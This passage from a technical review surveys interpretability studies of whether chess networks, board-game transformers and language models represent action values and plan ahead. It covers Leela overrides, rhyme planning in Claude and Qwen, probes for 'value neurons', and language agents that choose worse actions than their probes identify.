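The researchers then added a pattern to the network's activations that reduced the effect of the opponent's threats on its choice of moves. They chose the best setting using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With that setting, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 overridden puzzles. In the general set, it solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

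This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the override, and random steering directions helped much less. But the steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so it did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive will also help it find some new ones.

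The training objective does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the overridden puzzles, the search gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. These positions probably never came up in training, and the network's tendency to choose safe moves may work well in more typical ones. The last layer is useful overall. In a tournament between layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the layer before it.

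In 97.0% of these puzzles, the same network's value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the policy chose. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and choice in language agents. Here, though, the value head had an advantage because it received the board after each move, while the policy received only the board before the move. A program that tried both moves and compared their values would usually have chosen correctly, but this does not show that the policy had those values available when it chose.

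### Tuning a network on its own games

Leela's policy network learned to imitate a search, but in these experiments it plays without one. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) asked whether such a network would improve by learning from games it played without search. They took a larger and stronger Leela network and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with the result of each game as the only reward.

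Their method uses the value head as a critic. V(s) is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, from the point of view of the player to move. After a move, it is the opponent's turn, so the advantage of the move is

A = (1 − V(s′)) − V(s)

If V was 0.55 before the move and the opponent's V is 0.35 after it, the move has an advantage of (1 − 0.35) − 0.55 = 0.10, and training makes it more probable. This advantage is a TD error without discounting. The value head also learns by bootstrapping from the next position.

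A policy trained this way can converge on one line of play and stop exploring others. To prevent this, Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty that grows when the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that the original network rated highly. They compared this with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety even among bad moves. They also trained a control network directly on puzzle solutions.

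| Training | Puzzles solved | Elo compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.85% | 0 |
| Self-play, keeping promising moves | 94.87% | +11.7 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.90% | −5.8 |
| Puzzle solutions | 96.80% | −258.0 |

Self-play with the new penalty raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% on a set of 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four. Its effect on playing strength was small, with a margin of error of about 8 Elo points. The entropy bonus produced just as many correct solutions but no gain in strength. The network trained on puzzle solutions became the best at puzzles but played far worse chess than the others, scoring 22% against the original network.

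This is a reason for caution about the other experiments here, which rely heavily on puzzles. A puzzle tests whether a player finds a decisive tactic when one exists. Most positions have none, and a player who keeps looking for sacrifices will lose. The steering that recovered overridden solutions may therefore have made Leela better at puzzles without making it a better player.

The self-play results also show how much the probabilities a policy already gives to moves limit what it can learn. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions. Training with the new penalty corrected about 41% of those where the original network had given the correct move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05. A policy gradient can reinforce only moves that the policy plays, so even an accurate critic helps little when the policy almost never plays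 the correct move.

Miłosz and colleagues suggest that self-play may undo the kind of override that Sandmann and colleagues found. Many of their results fit this idea, since the solution was the original network's second choice in 71% of the positions it got wrong. But they did not examine the network's layers after self-play, so the improvement could have come from better look-ahead instead of a weaker preference for safety.

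### A language model that writes out move values

The last network is closer to a language model. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer with the architecture of Google's Gemini models. Its training text covered only board games (chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex), so it can't hold a conversation.

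The model reads a position as text and writes a list of legal moves, each followed by one of 64 tokens that stand for ranges of winning chances. It can also write the position that results from a move, so it has both action values and a model of how moves change the position. The values came from game programs, as in ChessBench. The model also learned to end its list with the program's preferred move, which lets it finish won games without outside help.

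The researchers tested two ways to score a move, using either its most probable value token or the probability-weighted average over all 64 tokens. Suppose the model gives each of two moves an 80% probability of being worth a 50% chance of winning, and puts the remaining 20% on a 90% chance for the first move and a 10% chance for the second. The most probable value is 50% for both moves, but the averages are 58% and 42%. Averaging gave the model an Elo of 2923, against 2875 for the most probable token. The better result from averaging is consistent with the definition of an action value as an expected return.

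The researchers then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program builds a tree of possible continuations. It gets the legal moves, the resulting positions and their values from the model, so for chess it needs no separate copy of the rules. It then passes the values back up the tree to the current position. With 100 simulations per move the Elo was 2988, and with 2,000 it was 3209. These ratings are rough, partly because the search was too slow for the fast games used to set the scale.

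In internal search, the model writes the search tree itself. Schultz and colleagues trained it further on written-out search trees, and it played better when asked to write larger trees. In one example, its first list of values favoured a move to the square d6. After writing out three lines one step deeper, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model does this planning in readable text, unlike the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in activations.

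Search improved the model's play even though its value estimates were already good. An estimate can be wrong in a particular position, and looking a few moves ahead can correct it. Leela's search also recovered many of the solutions that its last layer had overridden.

These results show that a language model's architecture can represent accurate action values, use them to choose moves, and combine them with look-ahead. This is not evidence that predicting ordinary text would produce these abilities, because the training data included the value of each move, and few ordinary texts include the values of the choices they describe. Schultz and colleagues describe the design of good value functions for general conversation as an open question.

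Ruoss and colleagues included one general-purpose language model in their comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which received each game as a written record. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and had a rating of 1755 against bots. Its moves alone cannot show whether it estimated values, planned, or continued the record as a competent player would.

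## Planning ahead in ordinary text: rhymes and later tokens

The chess transformers that learned move values were trained on values from a program that had already searched ahead. In pretraining, a language model gets only text, so any tendency to look ahead has to come from predicting the next token.

### What next-token training rewards

The loss at position t, ℓₜ, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It depends on the model's activations at that position, hₜ. The losses at later positions also depend on hₜ, because attention layers can look back at it. When training adjusts the weights that produce hₜ, it therefore follows

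∂ℓₜ/∂hₜ + Σ ∂ℓₖ/∂hₜ

where the sum runs over all later positions k. The second term gives the model a reason to compute things now that only help later.

This resembles learning from a return because it adds up later results, but the credit goes to what the model stores. Pretraining gives no credit for choosing a word that makes the later text turn out better, because the next position always starts from the token in the training text, whichever token the model favours. This practice, called teacher forcing, means the model never has to recover from its own poor choices.

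The loss on the current token can still reward looking ahead, because human writers plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows. A model that has worked out the later word can predict "an" better.

### Preparation and by-products

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much models prepare for later positions. A model might compute some features purely for later use, which they call pre-caching, or the features that best predict the current token might also be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the gradient term that carries the loss on later tokens back to earlier positions. These models can still attend to earlier activations, but training never shapes those activations for later use.

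They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a number and a switch. It has to output the number if the switch is off, or the sum of a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. That sum is hard to compute all at once. The switch is on only 1% of the time, so there is a 90% chance that the network never needs the sine of a given number. The ordinary transformer computed the sines anyway and had an error of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1.26.

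The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the ordinary model's geometric mean probability for the correct token was about 13% higher. A model that could not look back at all had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the reduction in loss from context.

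The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had ordinary pretraining before the comparison, so part of the gap may come from retraining a network that already relied on preparation. A small gap also does not rule out look-ahead, because a myopic model can still learn to represent "accountant" if that helps it predict "an".

### Predicting the response from the prompt

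Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used a looser definition of planning. They counted a model as planning a property of its response if a probe could predict that property from the prompt's activations, before the model had written anything. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on six properties:

- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps
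- which animal would appear in a story
- which answer the model would choose after an explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

Small non-linear probes did better than chance on all six, even on datasets they were not trained on. Within a model family, the probes worked better on larger models. The probes also predicted response length far better than the models did when prompted to estimate it.

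But a property can be predictable without being planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later tokens, even though the task needs no planning.

They also repeated the animal experiment, this time replacing the activations on the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of stories for every model tested, and most stories kept the original one. The information at the probed position therefore had little effect on the choice, although a plan stored elsewhere in the prompt would have survived, because the models still had access to the rest of the original prompt.

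The correctness probe comes closest to measuring a value, which here would be the model's chance of answering correctly. But the probe may have detected only how difficult the questions were, and Dong and colleagues left open whether any of these representations influence the response.

In general text, information about later tokens fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict later tokens in passages from a large text collection. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found information mainly about the next few tokens, although it found information about more distant tokens when the task required it.

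### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Writing a rhyming couplet calls for planning ahead, because the first line restricts the last word of the second. A model could improvise most of the second line and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could pick the rhyming word first and write the line to end on it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what a network's layers compute. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token between the two lines. The researchers had expected the model to improvise its rhymes.

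The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". In another test, they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, the first line ended in "light" and the new second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line no longer rhymed, but it still led sensibly to the injected word. This is good evidence that the model can write towards a target, but weaker evidence of how often it forms one without intervention, because the researchers supplied the target.

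Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model did not always plan. They describe their examples as success cases and say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Forward and backward planning in Qwen

Hanna and Ameisen used these findings to define planning more strictly. A representation of a later word must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". That would not be backward planning, because the model doesn't need that representation to write "is".

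Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed in sentences like the one about the accountant. The two smallest always wrote "a". Models sometimes failed even when they had the necessary knowledge. In a similar test with numbers, small models worked out how many dogs were left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then searched the models' activations for features that represented the later word. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where a model had failed to choose it, while boosting random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers stopped the features from influencing other features, so the features for "accountant" raised the probability of "an" largely through those other features. These changes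 had little effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models wrote by default.

The result was different for couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it seemed to retrieve the rhyme sound only near the end of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of a line made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy the sound from there.

When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but this did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the replacement features still active, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning. In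 a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model did seem to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

### Repeating the rhyme experiment

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to steer the model. In every model, steering at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme.

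That alone doesn't show planning. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so changing that word's activations would also redirect a model that looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Maar and colleagues therefore tested the words in between. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the models complete what remained. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. After steering, they chose the new rhyme at a similar rate.

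This is evidence of backward planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found little. The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues' steering may have changed the subject as well as the sound, since lines ending in "pain" and lines ending in "sick" differ in more than rhyme. A change of subject could also make some final words more likely.

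Steering at the newline, where Claude's planned words appeared, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found a similar pattern with activation patching. A probe at the newline could predict the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, but replacing the newline's activations with those from a different couplet redirected the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. In that model, the rhyme information moved from the last word of the first line to the newline around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect.

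In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to extend the Claude result to four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a word at the newline in Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases but did not redirect the rhyme. His search for features was biased towards ones that make a model output a word immediately, so he also ran a test that needed no features. He took two poems that differed only in the last word before the newline and replaced the newline's activations in one with those from the other at every layer, but this did not redirect the rhyme either.

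| Model | Change made at the newline | Lines that ended as intended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a planned word | 70%, in 25 poems | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Replace activations at the best layer | 63%, in 5 pairs of couplets | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B | Replace activations, one layer at a time | Almost none | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | Replace activations at every layer | 11 of 1,260 (4 without the change) | Jacopin |

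Size alone cannot explain these results, because Llama 3.1 70B is larger than Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma 2 2B result is less informative than its sample size suggests, since that model produced the expected rhyme in only 28% of unaltered lines. A failure at the newline does not rule out planning elsewhere, because a model could store the rhyme at the last word of the first line and use it throughout the second.

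### Targets and values

The strongest evidence here shows a model representing a later word in its activations and choosing earlier words to fit it. Like the look-ahead in Leela's policy network, this doesn't require a value function. A value function would also have to rate the possible target words by what is likely to follow from them.

Claude had two candidates active at once, "rabbit" and "habit", but the experiments show only that suppressing one led it to use the other. Claude may have used "rabbit" because it is a more probable word after a line about a carrot. The results can be explained without assuming that Claude estimated how good either line would be.

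A better test would give the candidate rhymes different later consequences. The prompt could award points for a third line on a subject that one rhyme leads to more easily than the other. If the model compared the rhymes by expected return, the balance between their features should shift towards the rhyme that leads to more points. The shift should reverse when the prompt instead rewards a subject that the other rhyme leads to more easily.

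Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan, because a model trained on its own outputs must continue from the words it has already written. Maar and colleagues did find stronger planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. But instruction tuning usually includes imitation of good answers as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the difference.

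## Neurons that predict success in reasoning models

The rhyme experiments could provide evidence of planning but not of values, because nothing in a couplet earns a reward. Mathematics problems have a natural reward, because the final answer is right or wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. This is the value under the model's own policy, which researchers can estimate with rollouts.

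Xu and colleagues looked for this quantity in models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They report that a few neurons carry it, and they call these "value neurons" after brain cells that respond to expected reward. A neuron here is one of the thousands of numbers that a layer passes on for each token. Demircan and colleagues had found TD-like features for points in a game, whereas the reward in Xu and colleagues' work is the model's own success.

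### Training and pruning the probe

The researchers had each model write one solution per problem. They then trained a probe to output a value, V, from one layer's activations after each token. Training minimised the sum of its squared TD errors, which are

δₜ = γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) before the last token

δₜ = r − V(sₜ) at the last token

where r is the reward for the final answer. The discount is 0.99999, so a reward 1,000 tokens away still counts for 99%.

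Only the probe bootstraps here. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the probe could succeed however the model had acquired the information.

To see how many coordinates the probe needs, Xu and colleagues added up the absolute values of the weights from each coordinate into the probe. They removed the coordinates with the smallest totals and left the other weights unchanged. They tested the resulting probe on new problems, using the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

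Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC hardly changed when they removed 99% of the coordinates, and sometimes it rose slightly. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, removing 99% leaves about 51 of the 5,120 coordinates.

So few coordinates can be enough because the probe gives most of the others little useful weight, and because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. The other coordinates may still carry the same information. In an exploratory test, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that information about difficulty is spread over many directions in a model's activations. The two results are compatible because a signal spread over thousands of coordinates can still be read from fifty of them.

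The prediction is only moderately accurate at this point. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on competition problems (MATH500) with Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it and simpler predictors on grade-school problems (GSM8K).

| Predictor of success on GSM8K | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.570 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.640 |
| Earlier probe that uses all coordinates | 0.641 |
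| Length of the question | 0.661 |
| Value probe trained on MATH500 | 0.692 |

The value probe predicts success best, but only slightly better than question length does. On the small Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor. At the end of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8 in four models on another set of maths problems.

### Question difficulty

Before the model starts writing, the value of the state is the model's chance of solving the problem. This is the same as how difficult the problem is for this particular model, so a probe that detects that difficulty has found a kind of value. But the probe might detect only what makes questions hard in general, such as their length or topic.

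*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives some evidence against this. Linear probes on activations from before the answer could predict how hard people find a question and how often the model solves it, and these two signals contained different information. The predictions of success became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between predicted and actual success fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high one, although the model solved more problems at the high setting.

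A value function also has to change as the solution proceeds. If the model makes a mistake, its value should fall even though the question is the same. An AUC calculated across many problems can't show this, as Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, demonstrates with a simple formula:

AUC = λ × (AUC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between problems)

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. With one attempt per problem, λ is 0, so the AUC measures only how well the probe ranks problems. Suppose half the problems have a 90% success rate and the other half 10%. A predictor that uses only which half a problem belongs to, and no information from the solutions, has an AUC of 0.90.

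In 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut found that a problem's difficulty, measured by the success rate of the other attempts at it, predicted an attempt's success with an AUC of 0.873. The AUCs of more than 0.8 that Xu and colleagues found at the end of the answer come from other models and problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but difficulty alone can produce AUCs that high.

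Bulut then reconstructed an experiment from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which had predicted success from the first few tokens of a solution. The reconstruction used 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. After four tokens, the probe had an AUC of 0.849 across problems. When Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the AUC was 0.496. It stayed close to chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

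A probe trained on activations after subtracting each problem's average did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Only three problems showed a stronger signal. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probe may have detected that the model was about to answer without reasoning.

These tests cover only the beginning of a solution, and later activations may reveal more. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that activations predict whether an intermediate answer will be correct, most accurately just before the model writes it, but it does not control for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question, in a model that runs its layers repeatedly. It found an AUC of 0.740 on 73 pairs, but the signal tracked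 when the model stated its answer.

### Confidence

A probe that reads a finished solution may also be detecting the model's confidence, or signs of hesitation in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Their probe had an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the solution backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77.

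*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared probes with confidence scores calculated from output probabilities. In DiffuCoder, which writes code by filling in many tokens at once, the probe had an AUC of 0.842 and the best confidence score had 0.838. In Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence did better, with 0.703 against the probe's 0.677.

If only correct answers are rewarded, a model's well-calibrated confidence that it will eventually succeed is an estimate of value. The difference shows in solutions that have gone wrong without any outward sign. Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to separate two kinds of wrong solution. In one, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point they checked. In the other, it could at first, but after some step its chance of success fell to 10% or less and stayed there.

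A value function should give the second kind lower scores at the end. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final outcomes gave the hopeless solution the higher score in 76% of pairs. A second probe, trained partly on rollout success rates, did so in only 40%. The probes also differed in other ways, so their training labels may not explain the whole reversal. Still, both used the same activations, so how a probe is trained can determine whether its output looks like value. Xu and colleagues' value probe is also trained on final outcomes and could have the same fault.

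### Zeroing the coordinates

To test whether a model uses this information, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of coordinates (about 36 of 3,584) to zero in one layer at a time. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model tuned by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, which normally solves 75.2% of MATH500.

| Layer | Accuracy without the top 1% | Accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
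| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The damage was largely confined to reasoning, and the model could still recall most facts. These coordinates clearly matter for solving maths problems, but it is less clear that this is because they represent value.

A few coordinates in a language model often have values far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting them to zero in two Llama 2 models ruined the models' predictions, while setting them to their average values did no harm. These coordinates hardly vary with the text, and later layers rely on them as constants. If the value neurons include such coordinates, zeroing those neurons could break the model even if they carry no information about success.

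Xu and colleagues tested large activations as a possible confound in layer 2. Zeroing the massive activations there left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%, and the most damaging of four alternative interventions lowered it to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons. This makes the confound less likely in layer 2. But massive activations appear only after the first few layers, and the collapse to 1.2% happened in layer 5, where the control is missing. Results from other models can't replace that control, because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that removing massive activations severely damages some models and hardly affects others.

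Coordinates can also be essential without being unusually large or related to reward. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that masking a handful of neurons, chosen for how much they affected text prediction, could cripple a model's language abilities. The result on factual recall is only weak evidence against such a general breakdown, because a fact takes only a few tokens to state. If the damage gave each token a 0.5% chance of ruining the answer, a 5-token answer would be unaffected 98% of the time, but a 300-token answer only 22% of the time. A long task that needs no reasoning, such as copying a passage, would be a better control.

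Setting the value neurons to their average activations would show whether their variation matters. Changing them in a chosen direction would be even more informative. If the model uses them as values, raising their activations partway through a bad solution should make the model more likely to continue, and lowering them during a good one should make it more likely to start over.

### "Dopamine neurons"

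In the brain, dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Xu and colleagues looked for coordinates that track the corresponding temporal-difference (TD) error. They divided each solution into steps and estimated the value after each step from repeated rollouts. Since there is no reward until the end and the discount is close to 1, the TD error of a step is approximately the change in value.

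Suppose 5 of 10 rollouts succeed when they start from the question, 9 of 10 when they start after the first step, and 3 of 10 when they start after the second. The values are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, so the first step has an error of +0.4 and the second has an error of −0.6. A dopamine neuron should be unusually active during the first step and unusually inactive during the second.

The researchers kept only steps with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. Smaller errors can be sampling noise. With eight rollouts per estimate and a true success rate of 0.5 throughout, the difference between two estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.25.

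In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, coordinate 1517 of layer 5 behaved as predicted in several examples. In one solution that began with a low predicted value but succeeded, it peaked around token 300, when the model reached a key conclusion. In another that began with a high predicted value but failed, it dipped between tokens 400 and 600, when the model made a mistake.

The overall relationship is much weaker than these examples suggest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation with TD errors averaged 0.281 across layers at a threshold of 0.3, the best of the four tested, and 0.193 at a threshold of 0.4.

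Xu and colleagues also zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers. This moved the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect. They interpret this as a link between the two kinds of neuron. But zeroing just 1% had already severely impaired the smaller model's reasoning, so zeroing 20% might change almost any later coordinate.

A jump in value may not mark an insight either. Bulut gave two small models 1,024 tokens of reasoning to finish partial solutions, and found that many apparent breakthroughs were points where the remaining work first fit within this limit. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs passed a test for whether a partial solution helped more than fresh attempts could. A coordinate that tracked how much work was left could therefore rise and fall with value.

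The TD-error signal can help guide a search. Xu and colleagues used a "dopamine" probe trained on MATH500 to score reasoning steps in a search on GSM8K. This raised accuracy to 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for both greedy decoding and random selection. A scorer using Yuan and colleagues' log-ratio method reached 92.8%. The activations therefore contain information that helps to choose between steps, and a training algorithm could use similar information as a baseline. But in this experiment the search program acts on the scores, so the result does not show that the model acts on this information by itself.

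A good TD-error signal should also help find the step that ruins a solution. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to do this, but no individual probe beat a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the solution. A probe trained on rollout success rates did worse than this rule in all five training runs. The test is hard because whether a step was fatal depends partly on what the model wrote afterwards, which was not in the probe's input. In the 8-billion-parameter model, predicted success dipped at the fatal step compared with other steps at similar positions, but the researchers detected no such dip in the smaller model.

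### Before reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence comes from models that developers had tuned by reinforcement learning, often with a reward for correct answers. The value neurons could be a product of that training, in which case they would be weak evidence about what models learn from predicting text.

Xu and colleagues trained probes on the original Qwen-2.5-7B and on two versions tuned by reinforcement learning. The original shared about 16 of its top 36 coordinates with each tuned version, compared with less than one expected by chance, so reinforcement learning probably did not create these coordinates from scratch.

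The chance baseline may be too low, however. It assumes that the probes' coordinates are selected independently, but the listed settings use the same random seed for all of them. If the probes also started from the same weights, their selections would tend to overlap regardless of what they learned. The overlap between probes trained on shuffled outcomes would be a fairer baseline. The comparison also covers only the coordinates' positions. The zeroing results come from a tuned model, so they do not show whether the original model depends on the same coordinates to solve problems.

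## Agents that represent the better action and choose the worse one

A model can use an estimate of how likely a solution is to succeed to detect that something has gone wrong, but it needs action values to tell which action would help. Luo and colleagues looked for action values in language agents that often got stuck in loops, such as moving back and forth between two squares or clicking on the same product repeatedly. They wanted to know whether these agents failed to estimate the consequences of their actions, or estimated them and chose badly anyway.

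They studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and left all the weights unchanged.

### Action values in a grid and a shop

In the grid task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid with obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far, so it doesn't have to remember the map. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13% of the maps, GPT-OSS on 55% and the larger Qwen model on 58%.

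The researchers defined the value of a move as minus the number of steps left to the goal after it, by the shortest path on the map seen so far, with unseen squares treated as free. In one example, the agent is three squares below the goal and has an obstacle directly above it. Moving right leaves 4 steps, a value of −4. Moving down leaves 6 steps, a value of −6, because the agent then has to go around the obstacle. Their baseline was the distance to the goal ignoring obstacles, which is 4 after either move.

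In WebShop, the agent gets a shopping instruction and has 15 steps to search, click and buy. Its only reward is a score between 0 and 1 at the end, based on how well the purchase matches the instruction. There is no map from which to calculate values, so the researchers took states where the model was about to click on a product. They had it continue 40 times from each of two or three candidate products and averaged the rewards for each product to estimate Q(s,a) under the model's own policy. The baseline here ranked products by the words they shared with the instruction.

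Luo and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations recorded before the model wrote anything. The grid probe predicted the values of all four moves, and the shop probe predicted which of two products had the higher value. The grid probe did well even where a detour made the baseline misleading. In the shop, word overlap alone was a strong predictor.

### How often the choice and the probe disagree

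The table gives the percentage of states in which the probe and the model's choice were right or wrong.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
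| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probe identified the best move at least about 98% of the time, but the smaller Qwen model chose it only 41% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. It resembles what happened in the puzzles where Leela's last layers overrode a correct solution.

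The fact that the model was rarely right when the probe was wrong adds little, because a probe that is right 98% of the time leaves only 2% of states where that could happen. It is more informative to compare the model's choices when the probe was right with those when it was wrong. In the shop, both Qwen models chose the better product about as often in either case. The smaller model did so in 48% of the states where the probe was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, and the larger model in 50% and 48%. If the choices depended on the values that the probe reads, they should have been better when those values were right.

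However, the researchers selected shop states in a way that makes the models look worse than they are. They kept only states where the model's own samples included at least two different products, which left out states where it always chose the same one. They also counted a product as better if its average reward was higher by any amount. If the rewards of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages of 40 runs has a standard error of about 0.09. Some of the "wrong" choices may therefore have been no worse than the alternative. In the grid, looping may inflate the gap, because an agent in a loop makes the same mistake many times.

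### The probe's advantages

The grid probe was trained on correct answers for 1,200 maps, while the model had only the instructions in its prompt, so the probe may have computed values that the model never did. This is less likely because the probe is linear, and a simple sum over squares generally can't find shortest paths around obstacles. Training the same probe on the raw map or on a network with random weights would be a better check.

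On the grid, the probe predicts how far the agent would have to walk if it took the shortest path and met no new obstacles. That is a reasonable definition of the better move, but it is closer to the value under good play than to the model's own expected return. The smaller Qwen model fails on most maps, so its chance of success is low after almost any move. The shop values measure the model's own returns, and the probe was less accurate on them, at 80–84%.

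Neither Qwen model wrote out any reasoning before acting, and GPT-OSS ran at its lowest reasoning setting. A model that compared the routes in writing might use information it ignores when it answers immediately.

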